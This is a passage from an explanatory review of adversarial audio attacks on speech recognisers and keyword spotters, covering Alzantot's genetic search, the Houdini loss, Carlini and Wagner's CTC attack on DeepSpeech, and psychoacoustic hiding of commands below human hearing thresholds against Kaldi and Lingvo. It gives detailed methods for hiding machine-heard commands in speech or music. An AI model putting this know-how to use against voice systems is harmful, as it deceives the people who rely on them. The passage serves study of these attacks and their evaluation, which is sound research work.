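p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / sum over all copies j of exp(s(j) / T)

where s(i) is the copy's score and T is a constant called the temperature. At a low temperature, the best copies become the parents of nearly every child. A higher one gives weaker copies more of a chance, which keeps the population varied.

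The search depends on the scores. A copy that raises the probability of "no" from 1% to 3% is still classified as "yes", but the scores show that it is an improvement. If the program had only the label, it could not rank the unsuccessful copies.

To keep the noise quiet, the program altered only the eight least significant bits of any 16-bit sample. No sample could therefore change by more than 255 units, less than 1% of the largest value the format allows. A change of 255 units is 32 dB below the peak of a clip that peaks at 10,000 units, and closer to the peak of a quieter clip.

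Alzantot and colleagues took 50 clips of each of ten words and tried to make the classifier mistake each clip for each of the other nine words. They succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts within 500 rounds. The median attack took 37 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card. They also report a 100% success rate for untargeted attacks.

Alzantot and colleagues recruited 23 people for a listening study. The participants labelled a total of 1,500 clips on which the attack had succeeded, without knowing the original word or the target. They gave the original word in 89% of cases, the target word reported by the classifier in 0.6%, and something else in 9.4%. They did not compare the clips with the originals or say whether they noticed any added noise, which Alzantot and colleagues expected them to hear as background noise. The paper gives no figure for unaltered clips, so some of the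 9.4% may come from recordings that were unclear to begin with.

Other researchers soon extended the method to speech recognisers. According to *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, Taori and colleagues began with a genetic algorithm and combined it with gradient estimation. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) describes an evolutionary attack by Khare and colleagues that favours candidates whose transcripts are far from the original or, in the targeted version, close to the wanted text. The black-box version of *MAIA* also uses an evolutionary search, and succeeded on 80.1% of attempts against a cover-song identifier and 77.9% against a genre classifier.

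### A loss for whole transcripts

A keyword spotter outputs a probability for each word, and an attacker can try to raise one of them directly. Word error rate, the usual measure of a speech recogniser's failures, is harder to work with because it counts wrong words. A slight change to the sound usually leaves the count the same, and when the count does change, it jumps, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Attackers can use the recogniser's training loss instead, but raising that loss is not guaranteed to raise the word error rate.

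Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, proposed a substitute. Write y for the correct transcript and ŷ for the one the network outputs. The network gives each a score, and the loss is

Houdini loss = P(score(y) − score(ŷ) < γ) × word error rate(ŷ, y)

where γ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The first factor depends on how far the correct transcript leads the wrong one. If it leads by 2, the probability is about 0.02. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5, and if the correct transcript trails by 2, it is about 0.98. As the network becomes more confident in ŷ, the loss approaches the word error rate from below. The first factor changes smoothly, so an attacker can compute a gradient, which lowers the score of y and raises that of ŷ. An accurate recogniser often outputs y itself, which makes the word error rate and the whole loss zero. For an untargeted attack,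 the attacker therefore puts some other transcript in place of ŷ.

Cisse and colleagues tested the loss on a recogniser similar to DeepSpeech 2 that had a word error rate of 12% on ordinary speech. They attacked 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, and compared the results with those of an attack that used the training loss.

| Limit on the change (ε) | Word error rate, training loss | Word error rate, Houdini |
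|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

As Gong and Poellabauer point out, this attack still altered spectrograms, so its limits are not comparable with limits on a waveform. In a listening test, about 100 people heard an original and an adversarial clip, then had to identify which of the two was played again. They could tell only 53.73% of the adversarial examples from the originals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This result appears to be for the smallest limit, so the error rate for an inaudible change is probably 46.5%, not 96.1%.

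The researchers also played clips to an Android phone running Google Voice, although they had no access to its model. The app transcribed the originals almost correctly but largely failed on the adversarial versions. The researchers give only a few examples and no error rate.

Targeted attacks worked poorly. When the target sentence sounded very different from the original, the recogniser made mistakes but did not produce the target. When the two sounded alike, the output came close. For example, an attack aiming for "a green thank saint frenzier" produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks "seem to be much more challenging" on speech recognisers than on vision systems such as the pose estimators and image segmenters they had also attacked. Their experiments could not show whether the difficulty came from the recogniser or from their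 method. About six months later, Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase they chose.

### Keyword spotters in 2025 and 2026

The classifiers attacked in 2017 and 2018 had between two and twelve labels and took clips of at most six seconds. Except in the Google Voice test, the attackers fed their sounds to the model as files. Alzantot and colleagues expected an over-the-air attack to be harder and left it for future work. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists a physical white-box attack from 2020, AdvPulse, that was tested partly on voice commands. The early attackers built each perturbation for one clip, whereas later attackers found single perturbations that work on many.

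Current classifiers of spoken words are more accurate, but an attacker who has the model can still fool them. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked a transformer that recognises 35 words from Speech Commands with 98.37% accuracy. They trained a second network to alter a compressed representation of a clip, which a decoder then turns back into sound. The trained network takes about 7 milliseconds per clip, compared with 13 seconds for an attack adapted from Carlini and Wagner's.

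| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 8.88% | 3.63% |
| Projected gradient descent | 45.65% | 12.63% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 77.60% | 66.22% |
| Earlier generator network (CGAN) | 93.72% | 93.56% |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 96.58% | 77.65% |

These figures are poor evidence about which attack is best. The paper states a limit on the change per sample for only the two weakest attacks and reports no noise level or listening test for any of them, so the generator networks may have succeeded partly by making louder changes. The low scores at the top of the table don't prove robustness either, because projected gradient descent ran for only ten steps, each as large as the limit.

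In *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025), an ordinary classifier of spoken Arabic letters also lost accuracy rapidly as projected gradient descent attacks grew stronger, despite the short clips and few labels. A version trained on such attacks lost only a modest amount of accuracy.

Attacks are usually harder without access to the model, and a home device may reveal less than Alzantot and colleagues could see. Many small devices reveal only the final label. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes attacks that use scores as generally stronger than those that use only the label.

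Small devices also store their networks with 8-bit numbers to save memory and power. This rounding makes the network's response a step function, whose gradient is zero on each step and undefined between steps. The survey *TinyML Security* (2024) reports that 8-bit networks resisted four black-box attacks better than more precise versions did. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) argue that this resistance is partly an illusion, because those attacks were not designed for rounded networks. They had an 8-bit image classifier label 50,000 images, trained an ordinary network on the answers, and computed their attacks on that surrogate. The classifier's accuracy fell by 47.3 percentage points, from 85.3% to 38.0%, compared with a drop of 19.7 points for the best attack that used the target's scores.

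They tested only image classifiers, and they assumed an attacker who can temporarily get hold of the device and feed it data directly, bypassing its sensor. Nothing in the method is specific to images, so it would probably also work on an 8-bit keyword spotter, but they didn't test this. Developers of keyword spotters have mostly worried about other problems. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025), a review of the field, mainly discusses robustness to background noise and distant speakers, and recommends adversarial training to cope with varied acoustics.

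## Making DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase, 2018

The number of strings a speech recogniser can return grows exponentially with the length of the recording, so no network can output a separate probability for each one, as a keyword spotter does for its few words. DeepSpeech instead outputs probabilities for its 28 symbols at each frame, and a separate decoding step searches for a phrase that fits these probabilities. To make it transcribe a chosen phrase, an attacker needs a loss that scores the whole phrase without knowing in advance which frame should carry which letter.

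Cisse and colleagues' Houdini loss had only made recognisers transcribe target phrases that sounded like the original speech. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe any phrase they chose, using the loss its developers had used to train it. DeepSpeech was a natural target because anyone could download it. According to *Project DeepSpeech*, Mozilla based this open-source recogniser on a research paper from the Chinese company Baidu, and it could run on a computer as small as a Raspberry Pi.

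### From frames to phrases

The recordings used to train a speech recogniser come with transcripts that don't show when the speaker said each letter. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that a fixed rule such as ten frames per letter fails because people speak at different speeds, and that marking every letter by hand takes far too long. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a training method that needs only the labels in the right order, whereas earlier neural networks needed a desired output for particular moments in the recording (*Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, 2008).

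One of the 28 symbols is a blank, meaning no character. Picking one symbol for each frame gives an alignment. To turn an alignment into text, the decoder merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. Writing "–" for the blank, the alignment a a b – – b becomes "abb". The blanks keep the two b's from merging. Without them, a recogniser could never output "hello", because the two l's would merge into one.

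The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, one from each frame. Many alignments reduce to the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is a sum:

P(phrase) = sum, over all alignments that reduce to the phrase, of the alignment's probability

CTC loss = −log P(phrase)

Suppose a recording has two frames and the alphabet is a, b and the blank. In frame 1, the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a, 0.1 to b and 0.3 to the blank. In frame 2, it assigns 0.2 to a, 0.5 to b and 0.3 to the blank. The nine possible alignments reduce to five outputs.

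| Output | Alignments | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "a" | a a, a –, – a | 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.36 |
| "ab" | a b | 0.30 |
| "b" | b b, b –, – b | 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.23 |
| nothing | – – | 0.09 |
| "ba" | b a | 0.02 |

The most probable output is "a", but greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame, picks a, then b, and returns "ab". It finds the single most probable alignment, so it returns the wrong phrase when several less probable alignments of another phrase have a higher combined probability.

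Beam search corrects for this. It moves through the frames with a short list of the most promising beginnings of the text, and for each one it adds up the probabilities of all the alignments that reduce to it. In the example it returns "a". A longer list takes more computing but makes the decoder less likely to drop the best phrase. DeepSpeech's documentation, *CTC beam search decoder*, also describes an optional language model that improves accuracy. In Hannun's account, such a model multiplies each phrase's score by a factor for how plausible the words are. The formulas that Carlini and Wagner worked with do not include this factor.

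The sum in the loss has too many terms to add one by one. For 100 frames and a phrase of 50 letters with no doubled letters, there are about 10⁴⁰ alignments. The program instead merges alignments that have reached the same point in the phrase at the same frame. In the example for P("a"), after frame 1, 0.6 of the probability has already produced the a and 0.3 has produced only a blank. In frame 2, both groups can continue with a, which gives (0.6 + 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.18. Only the group that already has its a can end on a blank, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The total is 0.36, as in the table. The calculation uses only sums and products, so it has the gradient that an attacker needs.

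### The objective and the shrinking limit

Carlini and Wagner measured a perturbation by dBₓ(δ), its peak relative to the peak of the original audio, and looked for the quietest one that makes DeepSpeech return the target phrase t. They replaced this all-or-nothing condition with the CTC loss for t. A CTC loss of zero means that t has probability 1, so the decoder must return it, but the decoder can also return t at a much higher loss. Greedy decoding already returns "ab" in the example above, where the loss for "ab" is 1.2. For one sound whose loss they plotted, DeepSpeech transcribed the target correctly once the loss fell below 10, which with natural logarithms is a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Such a small probability is enough because every other phrase has a smaller one. The attack still works if optimisation continues past that point, but it may add unnecessary noise.

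Minimising the peak directly caused a second problem, because the search tended to oscillate around a solution without settling. (The peak depends only on the loudest sample, and when the program turns that one down, another takes its place.) Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised the total energy of the perturbation and turned the peak into a limit, τ:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

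The program starts with a large τ. Each time it finds a perturbation that produces the phrase, it lowers τ and continues from that perturbation until it can't find another that works. It adjusts all the clip's samples together, whereas earlier work on garbled "hidden" voice commands built its sounds one frame at a time.

Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of read sentences. For each clip, they chose ten wrong transcriptions at random, requiring only that the clip had enough frames to hold the phrase. They counted an attack as successful only if DeepSpeech returned the phrase exactly. All 1,000 attempts succeeded, with a mean perturbation of −31 dB.

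Distortion varied widely around the average, with a 95% interval from −15 dB, where the perturbation's peak is more than a sixth of the speech's, to −45 dB. Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB, while longer original recordings were easier to attack. The two effects seemed to roughly cancel, though the data were too noisy to confirm it. Generating one example took about an hour on a single consumer graphics card, but the card could work on ten at once, which cut the time to a few minutes each, plus some individual fine-tuning.

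The single-step method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images could not make DeepSpeech transcribe a chosen phrase. At first the loss fell faster along the fast gradient sign direction than along the direction of a known adversarial example, but it soon levelled off, far from the target. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the cepstrum and the many steps of the recurrent network, which make the loss too nonlinear for a single-step attack. One step could still cause some error in the transcript, so the obstacle is specific to targeted attacks.

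### A quieter version for greedy decoding

Suppose the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech currently returns "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but reducing the CTC loss also makes the A more like an A and the B more like a B. That takes noise and gains nothing. Carlini and Wagner therefore designed a loss that ignores any frame in which the wanted symbol already leads:

loss for one frame = max(highest score among the other symbols − score of the wanted symbol, 0)

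(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would push the wanted symbol down. The accompanying text describes the version given here.)

This loss has to know which symbol each frame should carry, so it requires an alignment. Trying every alignment is out of the question, so the attack has two stages:

1. The attacker runs the original attack with the CTC loss until it succeeds, then reads off the most probable symbol in each frame of the result. This gives an alignment π that is known to be reachable.
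2. Keeping π fixed, the attacker starts again from the perturbation just found and makes it quieter using the new loss.

The second stage also replaces the single constant c with a separate weight for each position in the alignment:

minimise ‖δ‖² + sum over frames i of cᵢ · lossᵢ(x + δ, πᵢ), subject to dBₓ(δ) < τ

Some characters are harder to force than others. A single c has to be large enough for the hardest one, so it adds more noise than necessary to the rest.

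The mean perturbation fell from −31 dB to −38 dB, cutting its amplitude by more than half. The tradeoff was that the new sounds reliably produced the target phrase only with greedy decoding. With beam search, DeepSpeech often returned a transcription closer to the target than to the original speech, but not the exact phrase.

The two-frame example shows why. An attacker who wants "ab" fixes the alignment a b. The wanted symbol already leads in both frames, so the new loss is zero, although beam search still returns "a". The new loss therefore does nothing to strengthen the b in frame 2, and the penalty on noise favours letting it weaken. If a and the blank share the remaining probability in the same proportion as before, greedy decoding keeps returning "ab" until the b drops to 0.375. Beam search would return "ab" only if the b rose above about 0.55. The CTC loss keeps pushing the b upwards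 through this whole range, because it falls whenever the total probability of the phrase rises, and beam search compares these totals.

### Fifty characters a second, music and silence

The same method worked on stranger tasks, at different costs in loudness.

| What DeepSpeech had to output | Mean perturbation | Peak of the perturbation relative to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| A random phrase (CTC loss) | −31 dB | 1/35 |
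| A random phrase (improved loss, greedy decoding only) | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| Text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| A phrase hidden in classical music | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| Nothing at all, from speech | below −45 dB | under 1/178 |

DeepSpeech can transcribe at most 50 characters a second, because it processes 50 frames a second and each frame can supply at most one character. Someone talking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 15 characters a second. At the maximum rate, a phrase has only one alignment, as "ab" does in the two-frame example, so the attacker can use the improved loss from the start. But every frame then has to produce a particular character, with no blanks or repeats, which makes the perturbation louder.

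The same technique worked on music. Carlini and Wagner used five-second clips with no speech in them and allowed up to 20,000 rounds of optimisation, compared with 5,000 for speech. An attacker could therefore hide a command in a recording that listeners have no reason to think contains words.

Silencing the recogniser was by far the easiest attack. The attacker could aim for an empty transcript, but accepting any mixture of blanks and spaces worked slightly better because it gave the optimiser more ways to succeed. (A single sound that silences a recogniser for many recordings came later.) The ease of silencing partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress those the target phrase doesn't need and keep those that nearly match it. In a short recording, the attacker has to create characters from scratch.

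### The claim of 99.9% similarity

According to the paper's abstract, the attack can turn any recording into another that is "over 99.9% similar" and that DeepSpeech transcribes as any chosen phrase. The paper never defines this percentage, and whether it agrees with the −31 dB figure depends on what one compares.

The claimed similarity of "over 99.9%" probably compares the peak power of the perturbation with that of the speech. At the average distortion of −31 dB, the perturbation's peak has 0.08% of the power of the speech's peak, which makes the two recordings 99.92% similar. Measured by amplitude, the perturbation's peak is 2.8% of the speech's, and the similarity is 97.2%. In terms of power, "over 99.9%" means quieter than −30 dB, so the average example meets the threshold by 1 dB. The 95% interval is centred on −30 dB, so nearly half of the examples must fall short unless the distribution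 is very lopsided. An example at −15 dB would be 96.8% similar. The quieter examples at −38 dB easily meet the threshold, but they work only against greedy decoding.

Even the power calculation understates the perturbation, because it compares peaks. Speech has short peaks, quieter stretches and pauses, whereas a perturbation held under a fixed limit tends to be much steadier. Its share of the total power is therefore larger than its share at the peaks. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, ran the same attack on a newer recogniser and reported both measures for the same clips. The perturbations were 35.4 dB below the speech by peaks, which is quieter than Carlini and Wagner's average. By segmental SNR, they were only 18.5 dB below, which means they had about 1.4% of the speech's power, or 98.6% similarity. Segmental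 SNR is a severe measure because a pause counts as much as a loud word, but perturbations that would pass the test by peaks clearly fail it by this measure.

Carlini and Wagner ran no listening test, so none of these percentages measures what people hear. They compared the gap of 31 dB to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, and invited readers to listen to the examples. Such background noise is audible when nobody is talking, so the comparison suggests that a listener could notice the perturbation in a pause. Later researchers made the perturbation harder to hear by placing it beneath louder sounds.

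### What the attack needed

The attack was white-box. Carlini and Wagner expected others to extend it to black-box settings, as had happened with images, but they did not test whether their sounds also fooled another recogniser.

Adding random noise to an adversarial example made it lose its target transcript, even when the noise was too weak to change the transcription of ordinary speech. The quietest perturbation that works is only just strong enough to change the transcript, so a little noise can undo its effect. Adversarial examples made with expectation over transformation kept their target transcript under random noise at −30 dB, but their perturbations had to be about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude.

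MP3 compression has no useful gradient because it rounds numbers off. The attack therefore compressed the sound when computing the loss, but when computing the gradient it treated compression as if it changed nothing. Individual steps were often wrong, but the errors averaged out over many rounds. The resulting examples survived compression but needed about 15 dB more distortion.

Neither method produced examples that still worked when a loudspeaker played them and a microphone recorded them, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that the examples posed a limited threat in the real world. They left open whether the attack could work over the air, and other researchers took up the question within months.

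### After DeepSpeech

Mozilla discontinued DeepSpeech and archived its code on 19 June 2025. Slashdot's *Mozilla Formally Discontinues Its DeepSpeech Project* relayed a report that the project had been mostly inactive for years. Researchers still use it to study attacks. Months after the project closed, *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025) used the same objective, energy plus CTC loss, to test whether forcing a false transcript also makes the voice register as a different person's in a speaker recognition system.

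Some newer models still use CTC, although DeepSpeech itself has fallen out of use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which compares speech recognisers, groups open models by the part that produces the text. Of 60 entries, 20 use CTC, 26 use a transformer decoder, as Whisper does, and 6 use a large language model. (A few hybrid models appear twice.) An attacker can reuse Carlini and Wagner's loss almost unchanged against the CTC models, and uses the target model's own loss for the others.

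Pizzi and colleagues tried this on four recognisers, making 300 adversarial examples for each with up to 3,000 rounds of optimisation. The table gives their results for versions trained on clean speech.

| Recogniser | Exact target phrase | Rounds until the first success | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 100% | 155 | 18.5 dB |
| Sequence-to-sequence, larger vocabulary | 88.3% | 454 | 9.3 dB |
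| Sequence-to-sequence, smaller vocabulary | 98.3% | 107 | 19.4 dB |
| Transformer | 100% | 19 | 28.9 dB |

Newer recognisers were not necessarily more resistant to the attack. The attack on the transformer succeeded after 19 rounds, with quieter perturbations than for the other three models. Accuracy on ordinary speech was not clearly linked to resistance either. All four were research models trained or fine-tuned on 100 hours of read speech, so these results are not a guide to commercial systems trained on far more data.

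Whisper is a better test of that question, because OpenAI trained even its English-only versions on 438,000 hours of speech. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that the original attack had trouble with Whisper, mostly because the first word fragment was especially hard to push towards the target. Giving that fragment twice the weight of the others in the loss fixed this, a change similar to Carlini and Wagner's separate weights for hard characters. A likely reason is that Whisper chooses each fragment based on the ones before it, so a false first fragment makes the rest of the false sentence easier to produce. A CTC network lacks this dependence because it treats the output of each frame as independent of the others given the sound.

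With the adjusted loss, Olivier and Raj made Whisper return the exact target sentence for 53% to 100% of the clips, depending on the version. The average SNR ranged from 41 dB for the smallest English-only model to 27 dB for the largest multilingual one. The attack worked somewhat less well on the multilingual versions. Olivier and Raj tested only 17 clips per model, so one clip changes the success rate by about six percentage points. The paper also requires at least 30 dB for a success but reports lower averages for the two largest multilingual models, so the top of the range is more reliable than the exact rate for any one model. Attacking the medium-sized model took about 25 minutes per clip on a data-centre graphics card.

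The method is still weak in a real room, though less so than before. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, optimised the CTC loss over more than 700 simulated rooms at once and penalised any part of the perturbation that the original sound would not mask. The best result, played from a small portable loudspeaker to a laptop, produced the exact phrase in four of ten playbacks and took 11.5 hours to compute. People could still hear the perturbation as noise. To Protopopov's surprise, attacks with the penalty succeeded more often, but their optimisation also ran several times longer, which may explain the gain.

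Access to the model remains the strongest limit on these attacks. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four black-box methods that used surrogates with CTC to attack Whisper-small. None changed its word error rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points from a baseline of roughly 4%. The perturbations did transfer well to other recognisers that combine CTC with self-supervised training, in which the network first learns from speech without transcripts. The paper attributes the failure on Whisper to its different design. The success of Nafez and colleagues against private versions of public models fits this explanation, because the target was derived from their surrogate.

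## Perturbations hidden beneath louder sounds, 2018–2019

Carlini and Wagner kept their perturbations quiet by limiting their peak amplitude. But whether a person notices a faint noise depends on what other sounds are playing at that moment and at which frequencies. In 2018 and 2019, two groups of researchers replaced the limit with a model of human hearing, the same kind that MP3 encoders use to decide which parts of a recording to discard.

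### What a loud sound hides

People cannot hear a tone below a certain level, even in a silent room. This threshold in quiet is lowest at around 3,000 to 4,000 Hz and rises steeply towards both ends of the hearing range. Louder sounds raise the hearing threshold, an effect called auditory masking. *Dompteur* describes two forms of masking. In frequency masking, a strong tone makes weaker tones at nearby frequencies inaudible. In temporal masking, a loud sound hides a weaker one at the same frequency shortly afterwards, because the ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover. It can also hide a weaker sound that came slightly earlier, though much less effectively.

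For each short stretch of a recording, an MP3 encoder calculates how loud an error can be before listeners would hear it over the original sound. It then stores the sound less precisely wherever the errors will stay below that threshold. An attacker can use the same thresholds to keep a perturbation quiet enough for the original sound to cover it.

### The threshold for a single frame

The appendix to *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Yao Qin, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, gives a version of the calculation simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a frame contains a single strong tone at 1,000 Hz.

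1. The program scales the spectrum so that its loudest component is at 96 dB. A sound file has no loudness of its own until someone plays it, so the model has to assume one. Here the tone gets 96 dB.
2. It looks for maskers, which are peaks that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the hearing range into 24 bands that follow the ear's own resolution. The tone, at 8.5 Bark, is the only masker.
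3. It sets the threshold at the masker's own frequency: 96 − 6.025 − 0.275 × 8.5 = 87.6 dB.
4. It lowers the threshold with distance from the masker, by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher ones, the slope depends on how loud the masker is: 27 − 0.37 × (96 − 40) = 6.3 dB per Bark.
5. It adds the power of the thresholds from all the maskers to that of the threshold in quiet.

Leaving out a small correction for energy in the neighbouring frequency steps, the result is as follows.

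| Frequency | Threshold in quiet | Threshold with the tone | Loudest hidden sound, relative to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 6.3 dB | 6.3 dB | −90 dB |
| 800 Hz | 4.2 dB | 50.7 dB | −45 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3.4 dB | 87.6 dB | −8 dB |
| 2,000 Hz | −0.3 dB | 58.8 dB | −37 dB |
| 4,000 Hz | −3.4 dB | 32.7 dB | −63 dB |

The tone hides a lot of sound above its own frequency but almost none an octave below it. A limit that is the same at every frequency cannot match this pattern. If an attacker kept every component of the perturbation 40 dB below the tone, the limit would be 56 dB. That is about 32 dB lower than necessary right beside the tone and 50 dB too high at 500 Hz, where a listener would plainly hear the noise.

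In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) had 18 people judge adversarial examples and also found that the usual measures of distortion did not reliably indicate what listeners perceive. On the paper's demonstration page, one perturbation measures −48 dB by the standard method and −25 dB by the stricter one they propose.

The masking model also has weaknesses. It assumes a particular playback volume, so turning up the sound could reveal components that were hidden only by the threshold in quiet. Qin and colleagues used only frequency masking, with frames of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), so one threshold covers the whole frame, including any pause before a word begins. However, they treated every masker as a pure tone, which made their thresholds more conservative because noise-like sounds mask more.

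### Psychoacoustic hiding against Kaldi

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) presented the first targeted attack on a speech recogniser to use a model of human hearing. The target was Kaldi, an open-source toolkit popular with researchers and also used by companies. Kaldi uses a neural network to estimate how well each frame of audio fits each of many small units of speech sound, then runs a separate search for the most probable sequence of words. The attack was white-box, and the researchers fed the sounds to Kaldi as files.

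Schönherr and colleagues first chose the timing of the false sentence. As with CTC, many frame-by-frame sequences produce the same text, and some are much closer to the original sound than others. Kaldi includes a routine called forced alignment, which normally matches a recording to its own transcript. They gave it the original recording and the false transcript, and it returned the timing at which the false sentence best fitted the sound. If it found no alignment, they divided the recording evenly among the units. Carlini and Wagner had needed to complete one attack before they had an alignment to refine.

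The rest of the attack is gradient descent on the waveform, with the hearing thresholds controlling where the changes go. For each time t and frequency k, the program calculates

headroom(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ

where H is the hearing threshold, D is the level of the change made so far, and λ is a tolerance, all in decibels. It sets negative headroom to zero, rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by them. A frequency with plenty of headroom therefore receives a large share of the next change, and one with none receives nothing. A second factor, fixed in advance, favours the places where the threshold is high. With λ = 20, the perturbation may exceed the threshold by 20 dB.

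The table gives results for speech after 500 rounds. The word error rate compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's sentence, so a low figure means a successful attack. The last column is the average amount by which the perturbation exceeded the hearing thresholds.

| Tolerance (λ) | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
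| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

The error rate can exceed 100% because Kaldi may insert extra words. Forced alignment lowered both the error rate and the excess. Without it, at a tolerance of 20 dB, the error rate was 64.29% and the excess was 7.04 dB. Even at a tolerance of zero, the perturbation was not entirely below the thresholds, because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

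The paper's headline success rate of up to 98% comes from a different test from the one in this table. The researchers paired 100 random recordings with random target sentences and allowed up to 5,000 rounds. The attack failed on two of the speech recordings at a tolerance of 40 dB, and on nine of the music recordings at a tolerance of zero. Strict hiding was therefore possible for most clips given enough rounds, but every round can add noise, and Schönherr and colleagues advise using a higher tolerance and fewer rounds.

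The error rate rose with the number of speech sounds packed into each second. It was lowest at about four per second, which is much slower than ordinary talk, so a hidden command needs a recording considerably longer than the command would normally take to say. Computing 500 rounds for a ten-second clip took under two minutes on a six-core processor, without a graphics card.

### What listeners heard in the Kaldi attack

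Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests with headphones in a soundproof chamber. In one, 22 people transcribed original and adversarial clips. None were native English speakers, and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, so their word error rate was 12.59% even on the original clips. It was 12.61% on the adversarial clips, and nobody picked up the hidden commands. Nobody recognised any speech when the researchers played the perturbation alone.

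This shows that the command was unintelligible, but not that it was inaudible. In the other test, listeners rated sound quality in the MUSHRA format. It covered nine recordings (three each of speech, music and birdsong), and the researchers kept the ratings of 27 of the 30 participants. Adversarial examples made with the hearing thresholds scored significantly higher than those made without them. Listeners still usually rated the original higher, and one birdsong recording was the only one for which they often gave the adversarial versions nearly the same score.

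Schönherr and colleagues reasonably point out that a victim would not have the original audio for comparison. But their results support "much less noticeable" better than the abstract's "barely distinguishable". They recommend music or birdsong as the carrier because an attacker who starts from speech also has to suppress the words already there.

### Finding a perturbation first, then hiding it

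Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a speech recogniser that consists of a single neural network and, like Whisper, writes the transcript piece by piece. They found that the hearing thresholds were hard to satisfy from the start, because fooling the network while pushing a large perturbation below the thresholds is too much for the optimiser at once. They therefore split the work:

1. Minimise loss(x + δ, t), with no sample of δ larger than ε. Whenever the attack succeeds, ε shrinks, as in Carlini and Wagner's method.
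2. Starting from that δ, drop the limit on its size and minimise

loss(x + δ, t) + α · average over frequencies of max(level of δ − threshold, 0)

The added term is zero at any frequency where the perturbation is below the threshold, so making an already inaudible component quieter does not reduce the term further. The optimiser can even make the perturbation stronger there. The program regularly checks whether Lingvo still returns the target sentence. If it does, the program raises α to put more weight on hiding the perturbation. If not, it lowers α.

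They applied the method to 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, and for each target they used a transcript of about the same length from another recording. Lingvo returned the exact target sentence every time. On the unaltered recordings, it transcribed only 58.6% of sentences entirely correctly, with a word error rate of 4.47%.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed simple control questions. They asked each person one of three questions about a series of clips. For comparison, they included adversarial examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

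| Question | Clips | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any background noise? | Original | 19% heard noise |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 66% |
| | Hidden below the threshold | 23% |
| Which of two clips sounds more natural? | Original or Carlini and Wagner | 82% chose the original |
| | Hidden or Carlini and Wagner | 83% chose the hidden version |
| | Original or hidden | 66% chose the original |
| Are these two clips identical? | The same clip twice | 85% said yes |
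| | Original and Carlini and Wagner | 24% |
| | Original and hidden | 76% |

Most listeners could hear the perturbation produced by Carlini and Wagner's method, even without the original for comparison. Their own paper had left open whether listeners could hear it.

For the hidden perturbations, the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, so someone who hears a single clip has little reason to suspect it. When people could compare a clip with the original, they chose correctly 66% of the time, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Their accuracy rose by about three percentage points in the second half of the session. The study ran online, and a careful listener in a quiet room might do better.

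### Simulated rooms

In the same paper, Qin and colleagues tested whether such sounds could survive playback, but only in simulated rooms. A program computed each room's impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a single click, from the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes last. Convolving a recording with this pattern adds a scaled, delayed copy of the sound for every echo. They optimised each perturbation over randomly chosen rooms from a set of 1,000, using expectation over transformation, and tested the results in 100 other rooms.

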